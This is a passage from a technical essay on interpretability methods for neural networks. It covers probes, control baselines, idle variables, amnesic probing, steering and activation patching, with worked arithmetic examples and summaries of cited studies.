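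The test case was again ELMo with real and random tags. In its first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the bottom layer, where the activations represent words without context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real ones (173 kilobits against 302). Accuracy at that layer was misleading for eight of the ten probe sizes, while the code length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten.

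Code length is a better measure than accuracy, but a carry would have a short code even if the activations stored only digits, because a probe can learn the weighted sum from a modest number of examples. A code length for carries therefore means little without a comparison to the code length for the same carries given only the digits. If the code from the activations is much shorter, the network has at least made the carry easier to decode.

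### Probing the inputs and untrained networks

That comparison is an instance of an older remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on something that can't contain the network's work. Pimentel and colleagues formalise it with what they call a control function *c*, which strips the activations down to some simpler baseline, and define the gain as

G = I(v; h) − I(v; c(h))

In practice they estimate the gain as the loss of a probe on the baseline minus the loss of a probe on the activations. They measured it for BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, in eleven languages. The baselines included fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, and by less than 9%. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates show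 how far an actual probe can be from the ideal one in the theory.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that random labels and stripped-down activations are nearly equivalent controls, with almost the same error when both use the loss. Their experiments support this less well than they suggest. Over 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity (the random-label measure) and gain (the stripped-down-activation measure) was between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages. They consider this high because accuracy and loss correlate about as weakly, but the two controls could easily lead to different choices of probe.

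For arithmetic, the natural baseline is a linear probe on the input digits. It gets every carry right, so the gain is zero whatever the network does. For answer digits the baseline is at most 75% accurate, which leaves room for improvement. The format of the baseline's input also matters. Llama 3 encodes 347 as a single token, so a probe on the raw tokens would have to learn a separate weight for each of a thousand numbers, and it would fail on any number missing from its training data. A probe on Llama's activations could beat it just because the activations represent digits, even if they don't represent the carry.

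An untrained copy of the network is a fairer baseline in this respect, since it has the same architecture and activation size. Its random layers can still make new variables readable by mixing the inputs and applying nonlinear functions to them. Hewitt and Liang put a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on its output found parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one, which suggests that the probe on the random layer relied more on recognising individual words. Comparing only accuracy would miss this difference and suggest that training had taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

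Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input token embeddings and the final linear layer that turns activations into answers. These networks reached 100% accuracy on adding ten-digit numbers (written with the units digit first), on addition modulo 199, and on deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses balances.

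They also trained only the final linear layer. This amounts to fitting a linear probe for the answer to an untrained network:

| Task | Accuracy of the linear readout |
|---|---|
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3% |
| Remainder after division by 199, training pairs | 47.9% |
| Remainder after division by 199, new pairs | 0.4% |

The textbook procedure for checking parentheses keeps a running count of how many are open. A linear probe gets this count right most of the time from a network that has never learned to count, so a probe score of 92% on a trained network would be poor evidence that the network follows this procedure.

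Even if a probe is clearly more accurate on a trained network than on its untrained copy, the trained network may not compute the variable. Training could have made the digits easier to read without producing a carry, and the probe could compute the carry from those digits. If the probe is equally accurate on both networks, the trained one may still compute the variable, and the probe may have found another way to get it from the untrained one.

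### Testing on new combinations

The results for division by 199 suggest another remedy, which is to test the readout only on pairs left out of its training data. The readout had memorised nearly half of its training pairs, but on new pairs it did no better than guessing among the 199 answers. If the test had included training pairs, some of this memorisation would have been mistaken for arithmetic.

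Ordinary held-out sums often include pairs of units digits that the probe saw in training. There are only a hundred such pairs, and several thousand random sums contain each one many times. The sum 347 + 253 may not appear in the training set, but other sums ending in 7 and 3 will. A flexible probe can therefore memorise the answer digit for all hundred pairs and score 100% on held-out sums. Excluding, say, twenty pairs from training and testing only on those prevents this. If the network represents the answer digit in the same form for every pair, a probe trained on the other eighty should be able to read it. If the activations only store the two input digits, a probe that memorised the eighty pairs has no basis for predicting the answer for the rest.

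Testing on new pairs rules out memorising, but it can't show whether the probe or the network did the adding, because a probe can also learn the weighted sum for carries, which extends to new pairs. A second change to the test set would expose a probe that reads only the nearest columns. The set should include sums such as 4,747 + 5,253 and 4,747 + 5,252, where the units digits decide every carry to their left. A random test set contains too few of these sums to reveal the shortcut.

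### Searching the network's own weights

All of these remedies keep the probe and try to allow for its abilities. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, look for the part of the network that produces the variable instead. Their method, circuit probing, works on one attention or MLP block at a time:

1. Freeze all the weights and learn a mask that switches some neurons of the block off.
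2. Adjust the mask so that the block's outputs lie close together for inputs with the same value of the variable and far apart for inputs with different values, with a penalty for every neuron left on.
3. Pick one example output for each value, and classify new inputs by the nearest example.
4. Switch off the neurons that the mask had kept, and see how the network's answers change.

The classifier in step 3 is deliberately simple, so that its accuracy has to depend mostly on the network's own weights. The clearest demonstration used a transformer that computes (a² + b) mod 113, the remainder of a² + b after division by 113. The network needs a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes both decoded b² with 100% accuracy throughout training. Circuit probing got 54.9%, where chance is 50% because two values of *b* usually share a square.

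The linear probe succeeds for the same reason as in the carry example. It can learn one weight per input value, so it can compute any function of a single input if the activations identify that input. For the same reason, linear and nonlinear probes decoded a² almost from the start of training. Circuit probing's accuracy on a² rose gradually, passing 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network's accuracy on new problems was near perfect only by epoch 17,500.

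Another of their networks computes (a² − b²) mod 113. The two obvious ways to do this are to square and subtract, or to multiply a + b by a − b. Linear, nonlinear and circuit probes all found the squares and not the sum and difference. The linear probe's result is weak evidence, because any network that merely stored *a* and *b* separately would produce it. From such a network, a linear probe can easily decode the squares but not the remainders of a + b and a − b, just as it can't decode the answer digit. The circuit probe's result is more informative, and interventions on the activations also pointed to the squares.

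Circuit probing has a version of the capacity problem, because choosing which neurons to keep is a kind of training. Zhong and Andreas cite earlier work that found accurate subnetworks inside untrained networks just by removing connections. A search over masks could therefore produce a variable that the full network never computes. The b² result is reassuring because the search could have built b² from *b* but didn't.

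A mask on a single block can also miss a variable that several blocks compute together, and Lepori and colleagues warn that a negative result doesn't show that a computation is absent. Switching neurons off can mislead too. When the team removed the neurons that the search had selected for b², the network's performance collapsed, although the probe had shown that those neurons didn't compute b².

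### Combinations with no evident purpose

A linear probe cannot calculate the answer digit from inputs that the network keeps separate, so decoding the digit shows that the network has combined them. This is a reason to probe for the digit, but a trained language model may combine its inputs in many ways that serve no visible purpose.

The simplest combination that a linear probe can't calculate is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The argument for the digits 0 and 5 also applies here, with "true" and "false" in place of the digits. If the two features are stored separately, the probe's best score is again 75% when the four cases are equally common.

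A 2024 experiment tested whether linear probes could read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were short statements about cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Probes on the residual stream after layer 14, at the final full stop, could tell whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". They could also tell whether exactly one of these was true, which is the XOR, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The model has no obvious use for this XOR. Other arbitrary pairs of features gave similar results, including whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

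After the model's weights were shuffled, the probes could still read the individual features, but the XOR score no longer exceeded 75%. So the effect here comes from something about the trained weights, since random layers of the same size don't produce it.

Several explanations are on offer:

- The XOR may be a side effect of interference. If the same attention heads help to write both features, the model writes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.
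- The model may compute many useful features that are correlated with "both are true", and a probe can add up these weak signals.
- The early layers may compute many combinations in advance, because they can't anticipate which ones later layers will need.
- Some XORs may be useful after all. Combining a feature with "not" could help the model to reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A toy simulation is consistent with XORs being readable as a side effect. In random networks of MLP layers with skip connections, XORs became readable only when the input repeated each feature many times, as language models tend to do. The effect also isn't universal. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, a probe exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training.

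The XORs also seem to be weaker signals than the features they combine. In LLaMA's activations, "not" and "Alice" varied along the first and third most important directions, while their XOR became visible only after the sixth. This affects how well probes transfer. If every training statement begins with "Bob:", the XOR always has the same value as "contains not", so a probe can't distinguish them. If the two signals were equally strong, the probe would learn a mixture of both, and its accuracy could drop to 50% on statements that begin with "Alice:". Probes often transfer better than that because the XOR is weaker. A probe for whether a statement was true worked on "Bob:" statements after training only on "Alice:" ones, but did less well on negated statements after training on plain ones.

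A linear probe can therefore decode an answer digit from the activations of a language model that didn't compute that digit as a step in adding. The activations may contain enough incidental combinations of the two input digits for the probe to compute the answer digit itself, as it does with the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

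## Variables that are present but not used

The controls described so far deal with probes that do the arithmetic themselves. Even if a network passes all of them and does compute the units carry, it may hold the carry at some layer and position but get its answer without using it.

A variable is used if changing its value inside the network changes the output accordingly. For example, if a network adds two numbers, changing the carry into the tens column from 0 to 1 should raise the tens digit of the answer by one. A variable is present but not used if a probe can decode it but it fails this test.

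### An idle sum in a three-unit network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove that idle variables are possible, using a network small enough to work through by hand. It adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units:

- u₁ = i + j
- u₂ = i + j + k
- u₃ = k

The output is 0 · u₁ + 1 · u₂ + 0 · u₃, so it depends only on the second unit.

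With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A person adding the numbers one at a time would also get 5 on the way to 9. The first unit always holds the sum of the first two inputs, so a probe can find it without calculating anything. But setting that unit to 0 or 1,000 leaves the other two units at 9 and 4 and the output at 9.

If the output weights are 1, 0 and 1 instead, the output is u₁ + u₃ = 5 + 4 = 9. This second network does add in two steps. Setting its first unit to zero changes the output to 4, and raising that unit from 5 to 6 changes the output to 10.

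The two networks have the same hidden activations and give the same answers on every input, so any probe of the hidden units scores the same on both. A successful probe is therefore equally likely under either explanation, which makes the ratio in the odds formula 1, and the result is not evidence for one over the other. Better probes, control tasks and untrained baselines can't help, because the networks differ only in the weights after the probed layer.

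Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so their example doesn't show whether trained networks contain idle variables. It isn't obvious why training would produce a value that nothing depends on, but it can happen in at least four ways.

### How idle variables arise

A network may produce a variable as a by-product of computing something else. This is one explanation for the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a small example of how it could work. The network there learned to compute ANDs of its inputs. A weighted sum of its neurons can also recover the XOR of two inputs, although the weights have to be about 2.4 times as large overall as the ones that recover a single input.

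Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on a network trained on this data still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both scores were about 63%, still above chance.

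In an artificial task, a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. The letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings and had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

A value can stay in the activations after the network has used it, because layers only add to the residual stream. Attention can also copy it to positions where it has no effect. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country, which the prompt doesn't name. Merin replaced all the activations at the city's last token with those from a city in another country. In 82% to 84% of prompts, the answer changed to the other country's capital, so the model uses the country there.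 The country could also be decoded at the last token of the prompt, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but making the same replacement there had no effect on the answer at any layer up to 20.

Whether a variable is unused therefore depends on where in the network one looks. Studies often probe the last token because the answer begins there, but in this case that would have given the wrong impression of where the model uses the country. Even irrelevant details can be decoded there. When Merin added a sentence containing a colour word to arithmetic problems, a probe that compared prompts differing only in that word identified the colour at the last token 99% to 100% of the time.

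**Correlates.** The probe may pick up something that varies along with the variable, while the network uses a different signal. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that ordinary least-squares probes are prone to this. Suppose the activations are described by directions that are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on a direction is then

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

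where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, *n* is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ = 0. A direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. A direction that hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, gets a weight of 10, although it carries much less information about the target. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

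Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the birth years that probes can decode from its activations for famous people. They replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone else, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the other person's. With a least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no change at all. With a penalised probe, it was 7.1, and a direction chosen purely for its effect on the answer did only slightly better, at 6.4. The model therefore used birth year along the penalised probe's direction but not along the least-squares probe's. Accuracy on held-out data doesn't reliably show whether the model uses a direction. On a toy transformer, the least-squares probe predicted its target about ten times more accurately on held-out data than the penalised probe, but changing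 the activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar partial mismatch in a probe that predicts whether statements are true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features, to compare the features the probe weights most with those that most affect Gemma-2-9B's True or False answer. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing 16 of the shared features changed the answer to 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

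*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that removing the probe directions for Sudoku and maze variables hurt performance about as much as removing random directions. The network may not use those variables, or it may use them along directions the probes missed, so a result like this doesn't show that a variable is unused.

The network may need the variable for a different output from the one being measured. Suppose a language model writes the answer to 341 + 252 one digit at a time, starting with the 5 of 593. The 5 doesn't depend on the units digit, 3, so if the model computes the 3 at the "=" sign, it isn't used until two tokens later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching, meaning that a model stores features for later tokens even if they are irrelevant to the current one. It also considers an alternative, "breadcrumbs", in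 which the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly served the current prediction. This favours breadcrumbs as the main reason that later tokens are predictable in advance, but it doesn't rule out pre-caching in particular cases.

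### Digits in another number base

The most direct test of an idle intermediate variable in arithmetic comes from Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their transformers receive a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, and have to give the digit in position *D* when *N* is written in base *B*, counting from 0 on the right. The formula is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 347, B = 6 and D = 2, the steps are 6² = 36, then 347 / 36 ≈ 9.64, which rounds down to 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. In base 6, 347 is 1335, and the digit in position 2 is indeed 3.

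Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On pairs of numbers and bases outside the training data, the networks were right 99.83% of the time on average. The formula suggests three intermediate variables: the power Bᴰ, the quotient N / Bᴰ and the rounded quotient. Linear probes could decode all of them, and in a plausible order:

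| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from *N*, *B* and *D* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, Bᴰ | 1.00 | Position of *D*, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| Quotient, N / Bᴰ | 0.96 | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | 0.96 | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | Output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from fitting the same kind of linear model to the three input numbers. Its low scores show that the probes weren't just exploiting simple correlations with the inputs. Untrained copies of the networks were a tougher baseline, because the intermediate variables could already be decoded from them substantially, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained networks. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for the power, but never more than 33% for the quotients.

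Darade and Thorat tested whether the networks follow the formula, as the probes alone would suggest. If so, the networks would work out the quotient at the position of *D* and pass it to the output positions, which would take the remainder. To test this, they interfered with the attention that carries information from the position of *D* to the output positions.

They first blocked only this attention, at different sets of layers. Blocking it at every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 barely changed accuracy (99.75%), and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 still left 91%, but adding layer 1 to the blocked layers reduced accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore get most of what they need from *D* very early, when that position has been through only one layer. This is slightly before the probe scores for the quotients peak, though the quotients were already highly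 decodable by then. The experiment does not show which information the output positions get from *D*.

They used activation patching to find out what information the output positions receive from the position of *D*. They recorded this information while running the network on a second problem, the donor. They then ran the network on the original problem, substituting the recorded values at every layer and leaving the rest of the network with the original inputs.

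For *N* = 347 in base 6 at position 2, the answer is 3. A donor with *N* = 500 and the same base and position has a quotient of 500 / 36 ≈ 13.89 and an answer of 1. If the output positions depended on the quotient from the position of *D*, patching in the donor's activation there should change the answer to 1. A donor that differs only in *B* should also change the answer, because both the power and the quotient depend on the base.

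With donors that differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the networks gave the original answer 100% of the time. With donors that differed only in *D*, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time and never the original answer. (Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 68% of the time, with large differences between the three networks.) The output positions get the requested digit position from this route, but nothing that depends on the number or the base. The power is the most striking example of a variable that this route doesn't pass on, because a probe could decode it perfectly.

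The quotient might still reach the output by another route. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention links that was enough to do the task. Starting from the output, they blocked one link at a time and kept those whose loss hurt accuracy. The circuits kept about 28% of the possible links between positions and still solved 93.4% of held-out problems. Of the 18 links that appeared in any of the three networks' circuits, 17 appeared in all three. In these circuits, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions mostly separately. They repeated the search with looser and stricter criteria and found no stable link that combined all three variables before the output.

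Darade and Thorat acknowledge that they didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and that the networks may compute a power and a quotient there. This kind of search also finds only one sufficient circuit, and there may be others. The experiments therefore rule out one route for the decoded values, from the position of *D* to the output, but they don't show that the networks never follow the formula.

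They also suggest that the unused quotients at the position of *D* are a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that help the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D* may produce similar combinations at the position of *D*, which comes after *N* and *B*.

### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

The variable in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) is less clearly unused. The networks in this paper learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with 20 or more types of bracket. Depth is the number of brackets still open, so the depths after each symbol of this example are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To close a bracket correctly, a network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

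The networks had two layers with one attention head each. A linear probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, compared with 0.35 for a probe of the distance between symbols in the nesting structure. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions these probes relied on from the residual stream and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Removing depth had almost no effect, and removing two directions for distance had none, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Blocking the attention link from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, and blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

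The networks find the matching bracket through attention, which may use depth and distance to locate it even though these variables otherwise seem not to matter. Attention weights earlier positions by comparing the current position's query vector with a key vector at each of them, and the network computes both vectors from the residual stream. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys instead, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably depends on the geometry that the probes decoded. This test is weaker than the others because it has no comparison with random directions. It removed 8 to 32 of the network's 64 dimensions, and removing that many in any directions might disrupt attention.

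The two results may be compatible because the probes were fitted to the output of the last layer, where attention has already found the matching bracket. If the removal took place there too, it came too late to affect the search and removed only a trace. The choice of score also matters, because the test measured only whether the network closed a bracket with the right type. Depth is useful for predicting whether a bracket closes at all. In the training data, a sequence at its maximum depth has to close a bracket next, and one at depth zero can't. The networks might use depth to predict whether a bracket closes but not to choose its type.

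### Weakly decodable values that matter

A network can also use a variable that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count from 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid. The network divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others and gives the final count.

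Huang and Chang gave a network an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy with B erased. It correctly counted two shapes in the first and one in the second. They then copied the activations for shape A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though shape A is identical in both images. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The activations for A must therefore contain information about the rest of the image that affects the count.

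Linear probes on those middle-layer activations predicted the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on the same tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer, so the count was present in those tokens but no longer used. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying its activations affected the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still gathering information from the shapes in the middle layers and overwrites any activations copied into CLS.

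Someone relying on probes would have picked the wrong layers for both kinds of token. But the middle-layer values are probably not an exact count. When the original image had three shapes and the altered copy had one, copying the remaining shape's activations from the original raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. The probes may also have scored badly because they had too little training data, with only 750 images for activation vectors of 768 numbers.

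Merin's experiments give a clearer example of a probe missing information that is present. In word problems, an ordinary probe at the last token identified a digit from the question only 12% to 27% of the time in four language models, where guessing gives 10%. Comparing prompts that were identical except for that digit raised average accuracy to between 79% and 88% in three of the models. The activations clearly encoded the digit, but they varied so much between questions that the ordinary probe usually missed it.

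## Testing use by changing the variable

The two hand-built networks that add *i*, *j* and *k* have identical hidden activations, so probing those activations cannot show which network uses the sum *i* + *j*. Changing that sum during a run identifies the network that uses it, because only that network's output changes. Researchers test trained networks the same way, by altering the activations at some layer and running the remaining layers.

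If a network follows a procedure, setting one of its variables to a new value should produce the output that the procedure gives with that value. Anything that doesn't depend on the variable should stay the same. A change in the output alone doesn't show that the network uses the variable, because damaging the activations can also change the answer.

### What the answer should become

In 347 + 253 = 600, the carry into the tens column is 1. If a researcher sets it to 0 without changing the digits, column addition gives 4 + 5 + 0 = 9 in the tens column, with nothing to carry into the hundreds. The hundreds column then gives 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. The units digit is still 0 because the units column comes before the carry, so the answer should be 590.

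Suppose a researcher changes the units carry from 1 to 0 while a network computes 347 + 253. If the network then answers 590 instead of 600, the altered carry probably entered its calculation where the procedure uses it, since a network that adds well would otherwise be unlikely to give that wrong answer. An answer of 690 would be much weaker evidence, because the tens digit would have changed but the hundreds digit, which depends on the same carry, would not. The researcher may have found a direction that affects only one digit of the output. Or the network may compute each carry directly from the input digits, which is possible because a carry is 1 exactly when a weighted sum of those digits reaches a threshold. In both cases the network isn't adding column by column.

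The test should include sums whose tens digits add up to 9, because the carry from the ones column affects the hundreds digit only in those sums. In 327 + 213 = 540, setting that carry to 0 should give 530, and the hundreds digit is 5 either way. Only one random sum in ten has tens digits that add up to 9, so an intervention that changes only the tens digit would give the expected answer on 90% of random sums. The test should also change carries from 0 to 1. In 347 + 252 = 599, setting the carry to 1 should give 609.

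### Removing the variable

The simplest intervention deletes what the probe found. Scale the weights of a linear probe to a vector *w* of length 1. The weighted sum w · h then measures how far the activations *h* extend along the probe's direction, and subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − (w · h) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2. Subtracting 2w from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is 0. Setting the weighted sum to 0 in this way for every input makes the probe's output the same on all of them.

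Removing a probe's direction may not remove the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two activations that both hold the variable, h = (y, y). If the probe happens to use the first one, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. The network's answers may become much less accurate or stay the same, depending on which copy the later layers use. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs *y*, because *y* is still available.

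Amnesic probing deals with this by repeating the removal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable, with weight matrix *W*.
2. Replace *h* with *Ph*, where *P* is a projection chosen so that *WP* = 0. This deletes every direction that the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until the best probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common value.
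4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the network and measure the damage.

They also remove the same number of random directions to measure how much damage comes from deleting anything at all. In a second control, they give the network the true value of the variable as an extra input and retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the removal probably destroyed little else that mattered.

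They applied this to BERT's word predictions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because each word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
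| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, and removing that information did not hurt BERT's accuracy. Parts of speech were only slightly easier to decode, but BERT lost a third of its accuracy without them. The last row is weak evidence about grammatical relations, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 directions destroys its performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much accuracy BERT lost when the property was removed.

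In these runs, the cleaned activations went straight to BERT's output layer, so "unused" means only that the output layer did not use the property. When they hid the word being predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, performance fell most for the middle layers, though the drop was small. They stress that their method removes only what a linear probe can read. Sometimes a probe at a later layer recovered the property better than one at the cleaned layer.

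The repeated projection can also be imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) retested it against two newer ways of removing information. It found that with repeated projection, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property did in two of three cases. That didn't happen with the newer methods.

In Jiang's experiments, whether a network appeared to use a variable depended heavily on how many directions he removed. He trained five kinds of small network on two tasks: tracking whether a string so far contains an even or odd number of 1s, and tracking the order of three objects as they are reshuffled. When he removed one probe direction, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy, which would normally count as evidence that they don't use the variable. When he removed directions until probes failed or 100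 were gone, they lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by at most 4%. One individual network was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions from it, a new probe for even or odd was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance, but the network still solved the task perfectly well.

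### Why removal is the weakest test

If deleting certain directions makes a network less accurate, the network needs something in those directions. This doesn't show that the network uses them to represent a particular value, because deletion gives the researcher no specific answer to compare with the network's output. When two numbers are added column by column, for example, the carry into the tens column is always 0 or 1, so the method gives no answer for a sum with the carry removed. The researcher can only measure the loss of accuracy, which has many possible causes.

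Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) make the same point about grammar in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks" after "the boy with the keys". If a researcher changes the subject's grammatical number from singular to plural, the result corresponds to "the boys with the keys", but no English sentence corresponds to a subject with no number.

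Canby and colleagues used one set of classifiers both to remove the subject's number and to set it to the opposite value. They then used separate probes to check the edited activations at BERT's final layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, setting the opposite value scored 1.00 for changing the subject's number as intended, while removal scored 0.33. For leaving the other noun's number alone, setting scored 0.72 and removal 0.78. Setting a value was therefore much more reliable overall, though part of the gap may come from the checking probes, which were trained only on ordinary activations and might misjudge activations with no number in them. Canby and colleagues also found that no method worked reliably at every layer.

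### A stack depth removed at the last step

Removing a variable can easily seem to prove more than it does. For example, in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on strings with several types of brackets. Each type has to balance on its own, but the types can cross, so ([)] is allowed. At every position, the network predicts the set of symbols that could come next. A closing bracket is possible only if a bracket of its type is still open, so the natural procedure is to keep a separate running count of open brackets, called the stack depth, for each type.

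A linear probe could decode these depths. On strings with six types of brackets, it was 85.8 percentage points more accurate for one of the types than a probe trained on scrambled labels. Singh took the single direction that dominated the probe's weights and removed it in steps:

h′ = h − α(w · h) w, with α going from 0 to 1

As α increased, the share of strings for which the network got every prediction right fell to nearly 0%. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is necessary for the network's computation.

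The experiment shows that the output layer depends on the direction, but not that the network computes depth step by step. Singh edited the activations after the transformer's only layer and passed them directly to the output layer, so no part of the network that could have updated a depth received an edited one. The output layer's dependence on the direction is not surprising, because whether a depth is above zero is almost the same as the answer. The result would be the same whether the network reached that depth by adding and subtracting one at each symbol or by comparing the total numbers of opening and closing brackets in a single step of attention.

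The score also exaggerates the effect, because one wrong position makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a network that was right at 90% of positions would get only 0.5% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. Accuracy per position did fall, but by less.

A better test would change the depth of one bracket type from 0 to 1 and check that the matching closing bracket becomes possible while the other predictions stay the same. To show that the network keeps a running count, the new depth would also have to affect the depths at later positions. Singh suggests interventions in the middle of the network as future work.

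### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction *d* to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

α sets the size of the shift, and the remaining layers process the shifted activations as usual. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes *d* from two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. A common variant, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), subtracts the average activations of one group of examples from those of another. For the units carry, *d* would be the average over sums with a carry minus the average over sums without one. Subtracting *d* while the network computes 347 + 253 should make it answer 590.

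Removal is a special case of steering. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out, deleting a direction also amounts to adding a multiple of it, with a strength that depends on the activations. For a direction *w* of length 1, that strength is −(w · h), which brings the reading to zero on every input. A researcher can just as well choose the strength that brings the reading to some other value *v*:

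h′ = h + (v − w · h) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading is 2. Raising it to 5 means adding 3 · w = (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.8, 3.4). Changing the reading is a much better experiment than removing it, because the researcher can use the procedure to predict a particular output. The experiment is better still when the quantity can take many values. If the reading is a running total, raising it by 3 should raise the final sum by 3, and raising it by 7 should raise the sum by 7.

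Steering often falls short of this standard because a researcher may just increase α until the output changes. This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the network normally uses it to represent the variable. A large α may well change the answer even when the direction has nothing to do with the variable.

### Swapping in a value from another input

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter doesn't have to choose an intervention strength, because the variable's new value comes from another run of the network. The experimenter uses activation patching to copy activations from this donor run into a base run, then compares the output with a prediction.

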